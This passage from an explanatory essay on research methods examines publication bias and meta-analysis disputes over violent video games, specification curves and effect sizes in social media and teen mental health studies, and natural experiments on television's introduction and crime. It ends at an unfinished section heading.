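- **Trim-and-fill** removes dots from the crowded side until the rest look symmetrical and finds the new centre. It then puts the dots back along with invented mirror images. Anderson and colleagues relied on it. It tends to correct too little, because it assumes that the most extreme results are missing, while in practice journals are more likely to turn down results that are merely non-significant.
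- **Regression methods** draw a line through the dots and extend it to an imaginary study so large that chance plays no part. In the invented example, the line runs from 0.66 through 0.17 to zero, which is correct.
- **P-curve** uses only the significant results. If an effect is real, most of their p-values should be very low. If there is no effect, they should spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, and a pile just under 0.05 suggests that researchers tried several analyses until one worked.

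Hilgard, Engelhardt and Rouder (2017), in *Overstated Evidence for Short-Term Effects of Violent Games on Affect and Behavior*, applied several such methods to Anderson's collection. In the experiments on aggressive behaviour, larger studies found smaller effects, and suspiciously many p-values fell between 0.01 and 0.05. Trim-and-fill lowered the estimate only from 0.21 to 0.18, while p-curve gave 0.08. Hilgard and colleagues thought the true effect was at most 0.15 and might be as low as 0.02.

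To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, an experimenter needs about 140 participants if the effect is 0.21 and about 960 if it is 0.08. Four out of five of the experiments that Anderson and colleagues had classed as best practice had fewer than 140 participants.

These supposedly better experiments also showed the strongest signs of bias. Anderson and colleagues had argued that good methods produced larger effects, but their quality filter had removed nearly all the non-significant results. This could have happened without anyone cheating, because a reviewer who expects an effect will look harder for faults in a study that did not find one.

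In their reply, *Violent Video Game Effects Remain a Societal Concern*, Kepes, Bushman and Anderson (2017) conceded that selective publishing had affected the field's conclusions. They removed outliers, averaged the five most precise studies and tried other corrections, including a model that assumed specific probabilities of null results being published. Most of the adjusted estimates were close to the original, so they concluded that the effects were real and only modestly overstated. Hilgard thought several of these methods were too weak to remove the bias.

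Hilgard makes the stronger case that the bias was serious, but the exchange can't settle the true size of the effect, because every correction depends on a guess about which studies are missing and why. He and his co-authors also found little publication bias in much of Anderson's evidence, the correlations from one-off surveys, although those correlations do not show what causes what.

Mathur and VanderWeele argue in *Finding Common Ground in Meta-Analysis "Wars" on Violent Video Games* that the rival meta-analyses disagree less than their headline conclusions suggest. Meta-analysts tend to report one average effect and whether it is significant, even though effects vary from study to study. After correcting for publication bias in Anderson's collection of studies, Mathur and VanderWeele estimated that 100% of the effects were above zero and 76% were above 0.10, but only 10% were above 0.20.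 These estimates are consistent with a small effect. But the calculation includes non-experimental studies, so a correlation produced by confounding would also count as an effect above zero.

### Fixing the plan before the data

In a registered report, the journal accepts the study plan before anyone analyses the data and commits to publishing the results even if they are null. Przybylski and Weinstein used this format for a study of 1,004 British adolescents aged 14 and 15 and the same number of carers. The adolescents named the games they had played most in the past month and estimated their hours. A coder who did not know the purpose of the study looked up each game's official European rating for violence. The carers answered five questions about the adolescent's conduct, such as whether he or she often fought with or bullied other children. The adolescents therefore did not rate the violence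 of their games or, for the main measure, their own behaviour.

Together, 37 earlier surveys with 29,113 participants had found a correlation of 0.21 between violent game play and aggression. Przybylski and Weinstein calculated that 443 adolescents would give them a 99% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20, and recruited more than twice as many. Their planned analysis found r = 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.10. They also found that adolescents who agreed that they spent "a lot of time playing video games" had worse conduct ratings (r = 0.25). They admit that without a registered plan, they might have made that correlation the paper's main finding.

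The researchers' registered plan still included a doubtful choice. They held constant how aggressive the adolescents said they were, using statements such as "Given enough provocation, I may hit another person". If violent games make teenagers more aggressive, this adjustment removes the effect the researchers were looking for. Holding lung disease constant would likewise lead a researcher to underestimate how much smoking shortens life. Without any adjustment, the correlation was 0.08, with a margin of error extending only to about 0.15, still well below 0.21. Part of that correlation may arise because boys both play more violent games and get worse conduct ratings.

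*The Question of Violent Video Games and Aggression* (2025) reanalyses the same data and makes this objection, which Miles-Novelo had already made in *Media effects research* (2022), a dissertation that Anderson supervised. The 2025 paper also criticises the carers' questionnaire and replaces the official ratings with a more detailed coding of the violence in each game. After these changes, it finds a positive link between violent games and aggression. The objection to the adjustment is sound, but the new coding is less persuasive because the data and the disputed result were already public, so the coding was not chosen blind to what it might produce. A positive link could also arise because aggressive teenagers prefer violent games.

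A careful experiment can rule out that last possibility. In *Null Effects of Game Violence, Game Difficulty, and 2D:4D Digit Ratio*, Hilgard, Engelhardt and colleagues randomly assigned 275 male students to play versions of a shooter modified to be more or less violent and easier or harder. An accomplice then provoked each student and gave him an opportunity to retaliate. Neither violence nor difficulty had a detectable effect on retaliation. A simple comparison with 275 people would detect an effect of 0.21 about 97% of the time, but one of 0.08 only about 37%. The result is therefore good evidence against Anderson's estimate but weak evidence against Hilgard's.

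### Months and years of play

Parents worry less about the fifteen minutes after a game than about years of playing, which a single laboratory session can't imitate. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2018) ridiculed a paper co-written by Bushman for describing a three-day experiment as "a long-term experimental study". Participants played on each of the three days, so the researchers were still measuring immediate effects.

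Simone Kühn and colleagues ran a much longer trial, which Ellwood (2021) describes in *Longitudinal study finds no evidence that violent video games lead to aggression*. Participants played a violent game every day for two months, and playing had virtually no effect on their aggression or their willingness to help others. Johannes and colleagues (2022) did not randomly assign players, but they measured play more accurately. They say most studies in this field never measure actual play, so they obtained records from the games industry. They followed 1,092 players of one shooter and 1,488 of another over three surveys and found no significant effect on aggression, according to PsyPost's *Playing violent video games does not appear to have a meaningful impact*.

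Two meta-analyses have pooled studies that follow young people for longer. Prescott, Sargent and Hull published one in 2018. Hull told Scientific American that they designed it to answer criticisms of the research that he believed were untrue. They included only studies that measured overt physical aggression and accounted for how aggressive the children were at the start. Across the 24 studies that qualified, children who played violent games became slightly more aggressive over time.

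In *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play*, Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020) combined 28 samples totalling about 21,000 young people and found an average correlation of r = 0.059. Publication bias does not explain this result. About 39% of the samples gave a significant positive result, close to what studies of this size should produce if the effect is real and nonsignificant results are also reported. The regression correction for publication bias changed the estimate only from 0.059 to 0.060.

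Both teams found a small positive association, but Hull considers it large enough to matter and Drummond and colleagues do not. One reason is that Drummond and colleagues used a correlation of 0.10 as a benchmark in one of their tests, while Hull set no such benchmark. A correlation of 0.059 accounts for only about 0.35% of the variation in aggression, but a small average change across millions of children could be important.

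They also disagree about the cause. Drummond and colleagues found weaker associations in better-designed studies, and the association was indistinguishable from zero in the studies that followed the most good practices. This suggests that flaws in the weaker studies created at least part of the association. Hull replies that the association remained when his team restricted the evidence to careful studies. But allowing for earlier aggression does not remove every confounder. If parents stop supervising a 12-year-old, for example, the child may play more violent games and get into more fights in the same year.

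Drummond and colleagues add that the associations were smaller over longer periods, which they regard as evidence against cumulative harm. This argument is weaker because children change games and habits, so what a child played four years ago is a poor guide to total exposure.

*The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression* fairly points out, in the proponents' favor, that some studies will miss a small effect by chance, so a few null results do not refute it. But the same reasoning counts against the older laboratory experiments, because they were small and far more of them should have missed a small effect.

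### Two readings of one Czech survey

In *Does violence in video games impact aggression and empathy?*, Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2024) separated two questions that most surveys mix up: whether children who play violent games more are more aggressive than other children, and whether a child who plays them more than usual later becomes more aggressive than usual. The second comparison is better evidence of cause, because a lasting trait or a home that is always troubled can't explain a change in the same child. The researchers surveyed Czech adolescents every six months for two years, starting at age 11, and concluded that violent games had no significant effect on aggression.

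Teng and Bushman reanalysed the data in *Best Practice Procedures in Longitudinal Research of Violent Media Effects* (2026) and raised six objections, including excessive missing data and an overcomplicated model. They found a strong positive association between violent games and aggression across children. But when a child played violent games more than usual, that child tended to be less aggressive later. This is roughly what one would expect if aggressive children choose violent games and the games do not make them more aggressive.

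Teng and Bushman offer another explanation, that the games may have affected children before the survey began, leaving lasting differences between them. Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2026) dispute this in *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research*. They argue that older participants should then differ from younger ones in how play relates to aggression and empathy, and say that neither team found this. The test is fair but partial, since it can't detect harm that was already complete by the age of 11.

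Scoring was a problem here too. Each child named up to three games, and Lacko and colleagues used the violence score of the most violent one. Teng and Bushman multiplied the average violence score by time spent playing, but their averages do not match the raw data. For example, one participant's games scored 2, 4 and 3, which average 3, but Teng and Bushman's file lists the average as 4. Lacko and colleagues tried several scoring methods and acknowledge that some results changed, but no method consistently supported the general aggression model. Teng and Bushman had also found that heavier use of violent games preceded a drop in children's ability to understand other people's feelings. This result disappeared in a stricter version of their own model.

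Lacko and colleagues complain more broadly that supporters of the model can fit almost any result into it. Supporters can count a rise in aggression as evidence for the model and explain no change by saying that the harm came earlier. Teng and Bushman suggest that a fall may reflect catharsis, the release of aggressive feelings through play, although Bushman has argued against catharsis for years. The complaint is justified unless supporters specify in advance how large an effect they expect, at what age and after how much play.

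### A retraction and some official statements

Most of these disputes concern judgement, but one ended in a retraction. Jodi Whitaker and Bushman reported in "Boom, Headshot!" that people who had played a violent shooting game with a pistol-shaped controller later shot a mannequin in the head more often. Patrick Markey and Malte Elson noticed irregularities in the data. Nobody could check the doubtful values because the original records were no longer available, and the journal *Communication Research* retracted the paper in 2017. Games might still improve people's aim, but this experiment can't be used as evidence that they do.

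Professional bodies have been slow to acknowledge the uncertainty. In a 2015 resolution, the American Psychological Association called the link between violent games and aggressive behaviour "one of the most studied and best established", as quoted in Washington State Magazine's *The evidence that video game violence leads to real world aggression*. *Prospective Associations Between Preschool Exposure to Violent Televiewing and Externalizing Behavior* notes that the task force behind the resolution had found insufficient evidence of a connection with delinquency or crime. In 2017 the association's media psychology division asked politicians and journalists to stop linking games to serious real-world aggression. Other researchers who tried to reproduce the task force's meta-analysis found that it had included some studies without relevant data and left out many available ones.

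The association revised its resolution in 2020. It still accepted a small link between games and outcomes such as yelling and pushing, but said there was too little evidence to blame games for violence. This is close to what the better studies support, except that the cause of the link is still disputed.

### Checking a body of research

These checks work for any claim that rests on a pile of published studies:

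1. **Did the researchers register a plan, and did they follow it?** Compare the main outcome in the plan with the one in the abstract. A registered report is stronger than a plan that the researchers filed themselves, because the journal can't reject it for finding nothing.
2. **Had anyone used the same score before?** If a questionnaire or task has several scoring methods, look for the result under each of them. A new score in every paper is a bad sign, even if each one comes with a good reason.
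3. **How does the average change after correction for publication bias?** Trim-and-fill alone is not enough. If several methods give very different answers, the published average is unreliable, and the largest registered studies are a better guide.
4. **Has an independent team repeated the study with enough people?** The sample has to be large enough to detect the corrected effect, which may take several times as many participants as the original. A replication that is too small can't count against the claim.
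5. **Would the outcome matter outside the laboratory?** Fights, injuries and reports from people who know the participant are closer to the worry than noise blasts. A study of pushing and shouting still can't support a claim about murder.

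## Whether an effect is large enough: social media correlations

Two teams that reviewed long-term studies of violent games found a similarly small link with later aggression but disagreed about whether a link that small matters. Researchers who study social media and teenagers' mental health have had the same argument since 2019, with far more data. Some call the link too small to justify new policies, while others, often describing the same numbers, say social media is harming millions of children.

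### Running every defensible analysis

Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski started much of the argument with a 2019 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They wanted to know why researchers kept getting conflicting answers from the same public surveys. One reason is that the surveys ask so many questions that a researcher can choose among millions of analyses. Another is the size of the surveys. With 100,000 participants, even a correlation of 0.01 is statistically significant, so a researcher looking for a harmful link will usually find one.

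Their solution was the specification curve, which shows the results of every defensible way of analysing a dataset. They applied it to two American surveys and a British one, with 355,358 participants in all, mostly aged 12 to 18 (Orben, *Improving Transparency*, a thesis chapter based on the paper).

1. List the choices. The British survey put 24 questions about well-being to teenagers and 25 to their parents. A researcher could average any combination of the 24, or any combination of the 25, which gives 2²⁴ + 2²⁵ − 2, or about 50 million, ways to measure well-being. Each can go with any of six measures of technology use, and with or without a set of control variables. That makes 603,979,752 analyses.
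2. Run them, or a large selection if there are too many. Each analysis gives a standardised coefficient, β, which is the difference in well-being, in SDs, between teenagers whose technology use differs by one SD. Without control variables, β is the same as r.
3. Plot the results in order, from the most negative to the most positive, above a grid that marks the choices behind each one. The median summarises the curve, and the grid shows which choices move the result.
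4. Compare the whole curve with chance. The analyses overlap, so their separate p-values are little help. Orben and Przybylski removed the link from the data, drew 500 random samples from what remained and ran the curve on each. None of the 500 had a median as large as the real one.

| Survey | Defensible analyses | Median β, all technology | Median β, social media alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth Risk Behavior Survey (US) | 372 | −0.035 | Not asked separately |
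| Monitoring the Future (US) | 40,966 | −0.005 | −0.031 |
| Millennium Cohort Study (UK) | 603,979,752 (20,004 run) | −0.032 | −0.056 |

Teenagers who used more technology had slightly lower well-being, and chance alone does not explain the difference. Orben concludes that technology use explains at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, which is probably too little to justify a change in policy. That figure is for technology as a whole and is the highest median among the three surveys. For social media alone, the median in the British survey was 0.9%.

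For comparison, she ran the same analysis on other items in the surveys. In the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, the negative link between eating potatoes and well-being was 0.86 times as large as the link for technology use. In the British survey, the negative link for wearing glasses was 1.45 times as large as the one for technology use.

Hardly anyone thinks potatoes make teenagers miserable, so surveys like these can evidently produce links of this size without any causal effect. But the comparison with potatoes is a poor guide to importance. In the British survey, the link for binge drinking was only 1.02 times as large as technology's, and the link for having been arrested was 0.96 times as large, so someone with the opposite sympathies could have used the same table to claim that screens are as bad as binge drinking.

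### Television, controls and heavy users

The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt, with two colleagues, replied in *Underestimating digital media harm* (2020). Critics who share their view object to estimates like Orben's on several grounds, and her own results help test some of these objections.

One objection is that "technology" is too broad a category. *Increases in Depression, Self‐Harm, and Suicide Among U.S. Adolescents After 2012* points out that several studies with small results included television, which has a weaker link with well-being than digital media. Teenagers have also watched less television since 2010, so it can't explain a rise in depression. The table supports the objection. In Monitoring the Future, the median for social media alone is −0.031, which is six times the median for all technology but still very small.

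The choice of controls matters more. In the British survey, the median was −0.068 without control variables and −0.005 with them. The controls included teenagers' attitudes to school. If late nights on Instagram make a girl hate school, and hating school makes her unhappy, this adjustment hides part of the harm, as in the registered study of violent games. But if she hated school first and turned to her phone for relief, the adjustment is right. A survey taken at a single moment can't distinguish these cases, so neither median is clearly correct.

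The result also depends on who answers the questions. When parents rated their children's well-being, the median link was practically zero. Unhappy teenagers may overestimate their screen use, or parents may not notice that their children are unhappy.

The most interesting objection concerns heavy users. Twenge, Blake and colleagues (2020) complain in *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being* that a straight-line correlation hides curves in the data. When they plotted data that Orben and Przybylski had used in a separate paper, heavy users of social media were twice as likely to be depressed as light users. *The Case Against Social Media* (2026), an essay by Haidt and Zach Rausch published on After Babel, cites a similar result for 10,904 British 14-year-olds. Those who used social media for five or more hours a day were about twice as likely to be depressed as those who used it for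 less than an hour. Among girls, they were 2.65 times as likely.

Those 14-year-olds come from the Millennium Cohort Study, the same survey in which Orben found a median of −0.056 for social media. The analyses use different outcomes and controls, but the two kinds of figure could both be right even if they used the same ones. Suppose hours of use and depressive symptoms are both normally distributed, with a linear relationship and a correlation of 0.10, and the 10% of teenagers with the most symptoms are counted as depressed. Then about 13% of the heaviest-using tenth will be depressed, compared with about 7% of the lightest-using tenth. The risk nearly doubles, although use explains only 1% of the variation in symptoms.

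### From a correlation to cases

The same arithmetic works for a correlation of 0.06, which is close to the one for violent games and to Orben's British median for social media. Suppose half of teenagers are heavy users and half are light users. The heavy users' average symptom score is then higher by 2r/√(1 − r²), or 0.12 SD. If 10% of light users exceed the cut-off for depression and scores are normally distributed, the cut-off is 1.28 SD above the light users' average. It is only 1.16 SD above the heavy users' average, so 12.3% of them exceed it.

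| Way of describing r = 0.06 | Figure |
|---|---|
| Variation in symptoms explained | 0.36% |
| Heavy users with more symptoms than the average light user | 55%, against 50% if there were no link |
| Heavy users above the cut-off | 12.3%, against 10% of light users |
| Increase in risk | 23% |
| Additional cases per million heavy users, if the link is causal | About 23,000 |

A sceptic can call the effect tiny based on the first row, and a campaigner can call it serious based on the last, without either making a mistake. Variation explained is a good measure of how well hours of use would identify the depressed teenagers in a class, and it shows that they would do so very badly. The number of additional cases is more useful to a health minister.

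The true correlation could also be stronger than the measured one, because people report their use inaccurately. If their errors are random and as large as the comparison with logs suggested, a measured correlation of 0.06 would mean a true one of about 0.16, and about 17% of heavy users would be above the cut-off. Orben acknowledges that poor measurement may have weakened the correlations she found, although errors that depend on mood could have strengthened them.

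These figures all describe size, but the last row also assumes that social media use causes depression. If depressed teenagers spend more time online but that time has no effect on their depression, the 23,000 additional cases still exist, but cutting everyone's use would prevent none of them. The true effect could also be larger than the correlation. If sociable, cheerful teenagers use social media more, their good mood could hide harm caused by using it.

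Haidt adds a reason why comparing users with non-users might understate the harm. An earlier essay on After Babel argues that social media changed life for a whole generation, including those who stay off it. If every teenager lost five points of well-being because friends met less often, and users lost one more point from what they saw online, a survey comparing users with non-users would find a difference of one point and miss the other five. The argument is logically sound, but it isn't evidence of harm by itself, because the survey would find the same one-point difference if the shared loss were zero.

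### Which comes first

Studies that follow the same children over time can at least show which change comes first. The psychologist Odgers (2024) criticised Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation* in *Nature*, writing that hundreds of researchers had searched for the large effects he suggests and had found "a mix of no, small and mixed associations". She argued that where links do appear over time, they suggest that teenagers who already have mental health problems use social media more, or use it differently. Haidt and Rausch call the evidence that social media use predicts later depression "clear and consistent". Recent cohort studies don't fit either description very well.

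In *How do social media use, gaming frequency, and internalizing symptoms predict each other*, Cheng, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) surveyed 25,629 adolescents in Greater Manchester once a year for three years, starting at an average age of 12 years and 7 months. In any one year, girls who used social media more had more internalizing symptoms (those of anxiety and depression), with correlations of 0.16 to 0.24. For boys the correlation was about 0.10. The researchers then compared each child with their own usual level, as in the Czech study of violent games. When a girl used social media more than usual, her symptoms a year later were no higher than expected (β = −0.006). The results for boys were also close to zero, and symptoms did not predict later social media use in either sex.

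*Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata, Otmar and colleagues, 2025), an American study with a similar method, had a different result. It followed 11,876 children for three years from the age of 9 or 10. Using social media more than usual predicted more depressive symptoms a year later in two of the three intervals (β = 0.07 and 0.09), but depressive symptoms did not predict later use. Parents or other caregivers rated the symptoms while the children reported their own use, so a child's low mood can't have produced the link by skewing their answers on both measures.

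Neither cohort supports Odgers's suggestion that the trouble usually comes first, and the Manchester results contradict Haidt's claim of consistency. However, the Manchester method can miss harm from steady use. A girl who spends five hours a day on TikTok every year from 12 to 14 never departs from her own average, so if the habit does her lasting harm, that harm will appear in the model as a stable difference between her and other girls.

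The two teams also describe similar numbers differently. Nagata and colleagues call effects of 0.07 and 0.09 medium, because about half of published effects of this type are below 0.07. Cheng and colleagues cite the same benchmarks but treat anything below 0.10 as probably not meaningful, which would include the whole American result.

In *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues (2026) counted cases instead of reporting correlations. They surveyed 1,195 young people in Melbourne every year and compared those who used social media for more than two hours a day with those who used it for less than one. After adjusting for earlier symptoms, bullying, sleep and other factors, they found that a year later the heavier users had 6.3 more cases of high depressive symptoms per 100 people (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 9.9).

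This raises the share with high symptoms from about 22% to 28%, an increase the researchers call small but many parents would not. If symptoms are normally distributed, the shift is about 0.2 SD, which equals a correlation of 0.10 if the two groups are the same size. That is the Manchester team's threshold. The Melbourne estimate is limited because it relies on self-reported hours from 2014 to 2021 and compares different children, who may differ in ways the researchers did not measure.

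An Australian study of 100,991 students in grades 4 to 12, by Ben Singh and colleagues, shows how misleading a causal reading can be. HealthDay's *Moderate social media use tied to the best well-being outcomes in teens* (2026) reports that among girls in grades 7 to 9, the heaviest users had 3.13 times the odds of low well-being that moderate users had. If 10% of moderate users had low well-being, this would mean about 26% of the heaviest users did, not 31%, because a ratio of odds overstates the ratio of percentages. But 1News' *Some social media use can benefit teen mental health* (2026) reports that non-users were also worse off than moderate users, with three times the odds among boys in grades 10 to 12.

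If the first figure proved that heavy use harms girls, the study would also prove that abstaining harms older boys to about the same degree. A more likely explanation for the boys' result is that a 17-year-old who never goes on social media often has few friends to talk to there. Brown (2026) also notes that the study counted only use between 3 and 6 p.m. on weekdays, so a boy who used social media only at night could have been labelled a "non-user".

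### Who is affected

An average can hide very different effects on different people. An average shift of 0.12 SD could mean that every heavy user gets slightly worse, or that a tenth of them get worse by 1.2 SD and the rest don't change. In the second case, nearly half of the vulnerable tenth would exceed the cut-off for depression, as would 13.7% of all heavy users, compared with 12.3% if everyone were affected equally. Parents and doctors would then do better to identify the vulnerable children than to cut everyone's use.

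Researchers can look for such differences by studying each teenager separately. *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* examines how use and well-being vary together in each adolescent over time. Studies like this need to account for chance. Suppose researchers question 100 teenagers 60 times each, and social media has no effect on any of them. If the answers are independent, about 22 teenagers will still show a correlation between use and well-being below −0.10, and about 22 will show one above 0.10. The differences between teenagers are evidence of different effects only if they are larger than chance alone would produce.

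Age may also matter. According to Vijayakumar and colleagues, *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* found that girls aged 11 to 13 who increased their use were less satisfied with life a year later. For boys, the sensitive age was 14 to 15. In Melbourne, girls of 12 and 13 had the largest increase in depressive symptoms, 10.8 cases per 100. But the boys' risk was also highest at 12 and 13, so only the finding for girls was replicated. Even that is uncertain, because the interval for the younger girls, 2.7 to 18.9, includes the estimate for girls of all ages, 6.7.

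The Educator's *Earlier social media use linked to poorer teen mental health* describes a survey of 365 Australians aged 10 to 15 with similar results. Those who had started using social media younger had more symptoms of anxiety and depression. However, among children of the same age, those who started earlier have also used it for longer, so it is hard to tell whether the starting age or the years of use matters.

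Searching for vulnerable groups can easily produce false positives because there are so many groups to try. Two sexes, three age bands and four outcomes make 24 comparisons. If social media had no effect and the tests were unrelated, researchers would still find at least one significant result 71% of the time. The Melbourne team reduced this problem by deciding in advance to examine sex and age. They found the highest risk in early adolescence for several outcomes, which is more convincing than one isolated result. But heavier use predicted more anxiety in boys and hardly any more in girls, which fits poorly with the common view that girls are the main victims.

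Sex and age may also be rough proxies for whatever makes a teenager vulnerable. In one study, how strongly early adolescents reacted when they compared themselves with someone better off, rather than their social media use, predicted increases in their depressive symptoms (*Affective reactivity to upward social comparisons rather than social media use predicts increases in early adolescents' depressive symptoms*). If other teams confirm this, it would help explain why total hours predict so little.

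### How small is too small

The Manchester team based its floor of 0.10 on the argument that variables with little to do with each other often correlate at about that level in large studies. This is a good reason to doubt that a smaller correlation reflects any effect, and the potato comparison supports the same doubt. But the argument doesn't establish how large a real effect must be to matter.

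Whether an effect is large enough depends on the decision. The smallest effect of interest is a threshold, set in advance, below which an effect would not matter for that decision. A school considering a few inexpensive lessons on cutting down heavy use might think them worthwhile if heavy use causes at least 1 additional case of depression per 100 heavy users. A government considering a ban for everyone under 16 might require at least 5, because the ban would take away something many teenagers value. An effect of 2.3 per 100, the figure from the worked example, would be large enough for the lessons but too small for the ban. People can dispute these thresholds, but they would then be arguing openly about the benefits and drawbacks of each policy rather than about whether to call the effect "small".

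Researchers can compare the threshold with the whole confidence interval. The Melbourne interval, from 2.7 to 9.9 additional cases per 100, lies above the school's threshold of 1, so the effect is large enough for the school if the link is causal. The interval includes the government's threshold of 5, so the government would need a more precise study. An interval from −0.5 to 0.8 would lie below both thresholds and would be good evidence that any harm is too small to matter for either decision. A non-significant result alone can't show that. The threshold has to be set before anyone sees the data, because afterwards each side will be tempted to choose one that suits its case.

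### Harms that don't depend on a correlation

Haidt and Rausch's strongest argument doesn't depend on the size of a correlation. After Babel sets out seven lines of evidence as if for a civil trial: testimony from young people, from adults who live or work with them and from company insiders, then one-time surveys, studies that follow people over time, experiments in which people cut down their use, and natural experiments. Haidt and Rausch separate two questions: whether the platforms are safe products for children, and whether they have damaged the mental health of whole populations.

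They cite internal research as evidence about safety. In it, 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances on the platform in the previous week. An unwanted sexual advance to a 13-year-old is a harm whether or not she later becomes depressed, so Orben's curves and the Manchester null result have no bearing on this evidence.

Other testimony is weaker. In Meta's research, about a third of teenage girls said Instagram made their body-image problems worse, while 20% said it made them better. The girls know how they feel, but they can't observe how they would have felt without Instagram.

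Haidt and Rausch also extrapolate too far from their best figure. They write that the 13% would imply about 5.7 million American adolescents receiving unwanted advances in any given week. That would require about 44 million users, but the United States has only about 13 million people aged 13 to 15. Even if all of them used Instagram, 13% would be about 1.7 million, which is still a great many children but less than a third of the published figure.

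## Cause without experiments: television, suicide reporting, smoking

No researcher can randomly assign children to grow up with or without Instagram, which is the main reason people still argue about what its correlations with depression mean. Researchers who studied television, news reports of suicide, and cigarettes had the same difficulty. They never agreed about the effects of violent television. Most accept that some reports of suicide lead to further suicides, and hardly anyone still doubts that smoking causes lung cancer. The level of agreement differs mainly because researchers could rule out more rival explanations in some cases than in others.

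### Violent television and the limits of controls

In the spring of 1969, at the request of Congress, the US government began a research programme on televised violence and children. More than fifty scientists wrote over forty reports for the Surgeon General's Scientific Advisory Committee on Television and Social Behavior. In 1972 the committee reported a "preliminary and tentative" indication that watching violence caused aggression. It thought any such effect occurred only in children already inclined to be aggressive, and only in some environments.

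Later summaries made stronger claims. In *Influence of Media Violence on Youth* (2003), Craig Anderson and other leading researchers called the evidence of harm "unequivocal". They put the correlation with severe violence at between 0.13 and 0.32 and compared it with medical effects that doctors take seriously, such as aspirin's effect on heart attacks. But doctors know from randomized trials that aspirin prevents heart attacks. A survey can find a larger correlation than aspirin's even if television does not cause violence.

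The evidence for long-term effects comes from cohort studies. In a well-known one, *Longitudinal relations between children's exposure to TV violence* (2003), Rowell Huesmann and colleagues measured how much violent television children watched at ages 6 to 10. About 15 years later, they collected archival records on 450 of them and interviewed 329. Both men and women who had watched more violence as children were more aggressive as adults, as were those who had identified with aggressive characters or thought the programmes realistic. The links remained after the researchers controlled for social class, intellectual ability and several aspects of parenting.

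Adult aggression can't have caused childhood viewing, so this is better evidence than a one-time survey. But it still depends on the researchers having measured everything that leads a child both to violent programmes and to later trouble. *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2008) shows how much the choice of controls can matter. In its American data, almost every characteristic related to test scores was also related to hours of viewing. By changing which characteristics they controlled for, Gentzkow and Shapiro could make the correlation between television and test scores either positive or negative, and highly significant in both cases.

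The best-known sceptic about television violence was Jonathan Freedman, a psychologist at the University of Toronto. In *Effect of television violence on aggressiveness* (Freedman, 1984), he accepted that viewing violence had a small correlation with aggression outside the laboratory but found little evidence that viewing was the cause. He later reviewed about 200 studies for a book, including 87 laboratory experiments. By his count, reported in The Nation's *Screen Rage*, 37% of the experiments supported the claim that violent media cause aggression, 22% were mixed and 41% did not support it. When he left out the experiments with the most doubtful measures, such as asking children whether they would pop a balloon, support fell to 28%. One experiment compared a bloody prizefight film with a dull film about canal boats, so excitement alone could explain the result.

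The Motion Picture Association of America, which represents the film studios, had asked Freedman for the review. He says he gave it no control over the content, and his opinion was much the same as in 1984.

Freedman's complaints about the measures are sound, but his tally proves less than it seems to. If violent films had no effect and every team published its results, about 2.5% of experiments would find a significant effect in the harmful direction. If the true effect were 0.4 SD, an experiment with 25 people in each group would detect it less than 30% of the time. Small experiments on a real effect would therefore produce roughly the 28% or 37% support he counted, although selective publication and flexible scoring could produce it too. In *Review of Violence's Impact Isn't a Rehash* (Los Angeles Times, 2000), Freedman insisted that the trouble lay in the results of the research and not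 in its methods. It lay more in the methods, because nobody can interpret the tally without knowing how good and how large the experiments were.

Some people on the other side were willing to do without good evidence. Orben quotes a 1989 editorial in *Pediatrics* that warned professionals against minimising television's effects just because the literature lacked "straightforward, statistically validated research". The Nation reports that the chair of the American Medical Association's board cited "political reasons" for the association's support of a joint statement on media violence.

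### When television arrives at different times

Families in a survey choose how much television to watch, and their reasons may also affect how their children turn out. But regulators and engineers decide when a town first gets a signal, and a family's problems don't affect that date. Researchers can therefore compare places that have television with places still waiting for it.

*Television exposure and children's aggressive behaviour* (Joy, 1978) compares three small towns in British Columbia, which the researchers called Notel, Unitel and Multitel. Notel had no television reception in 1973, but by 1975 it had received one Canadian channel for two years. Unitel had that channel throughout, and Multitel had it along with the three big American networks. In both years, observers recorded physical and verbal aggression among 120 children at play on the school grounds. Aggression rose significantly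 in Notel and did not change significantly in the other two towns. Notel's children having always been rough would not explain the rise, and a general increase in aggression among children should have appeared in the other towns too.

The weakness is that television arrived in only one of the towns. A new headteacher or a closed sawmill in Notel between 1973 and 1975 could have had the same result, and observing more children there would not have ruled that out. Joy was also unsure how television made children more aggressive. Their aggression took the same forms in each town, and aggressive children had the same favourite programmes as the rest. She thought the most likely explanation was excitement at something new, which might wear off, but she expected what children learned about aggression from television to keep the level up. Satellite television reached St Helena, a remote island in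 the South Atlantic, in 1995. Researchers observed playgrounds there before and afterwards and found no increase in aggression.

The United States had many more arrivals of television to compare. The Federal Communications Commission stopped issuing television licences in September 1948 because stations in neighbouring markets were interfering with one another, and did not resume until April 1952. Some cities therefore had television years before others.

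Karen Hennigan and colleagues used this accident in *Impact of the introduction of television on crime in the United States* (1982). They tested whether crime rose around 1951 in places that had just got television, compared with places still without it. They repeated the comparison for 1955, when the second group got television and the first had already had it for years. A recession or new police policy that happened to affect the early places in 1951 would be unlikely to affect the late ones four years later, so the second test helps rule out such causes. Violent crime, burglary and car theft showed no consistent effect. Larceny (theft without force or a break-in) rose both times, in both state and city figures.

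Hardly anyone had been worrying about theft. Crime shows of the time depicted it much less often than violence, so the team doubted that viewers were copying what they saw. They tentatively suggested that programmes and advertisements showing comfortable homes and new goods had frustrated poorer viewers. In a reprint of the study, Hennigan, Heath and colleagues (1984) also urge caution about the null result for violence, partly because the crimes that showed no effect were all more serious than larceny.

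Looking for a jump in crime in 1951 also could not show how television affected people who were then four years old. A chapter in the Freakonomics series covers a longer period. It reports that cities that got television early and cities that got it late had similar rates of violent crime beforehand, but by 1970 the rate was twice as high in the early ones. This comparison is weak on its own, because markets that had television before 1952 were on average five times as populous as the later ones, and much else changed in big American cities in the 1960s. Researchers found no relation between the introduction of television and violent crime in France, Germany, Italy and Japan.

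### Comparing older and younger pupils

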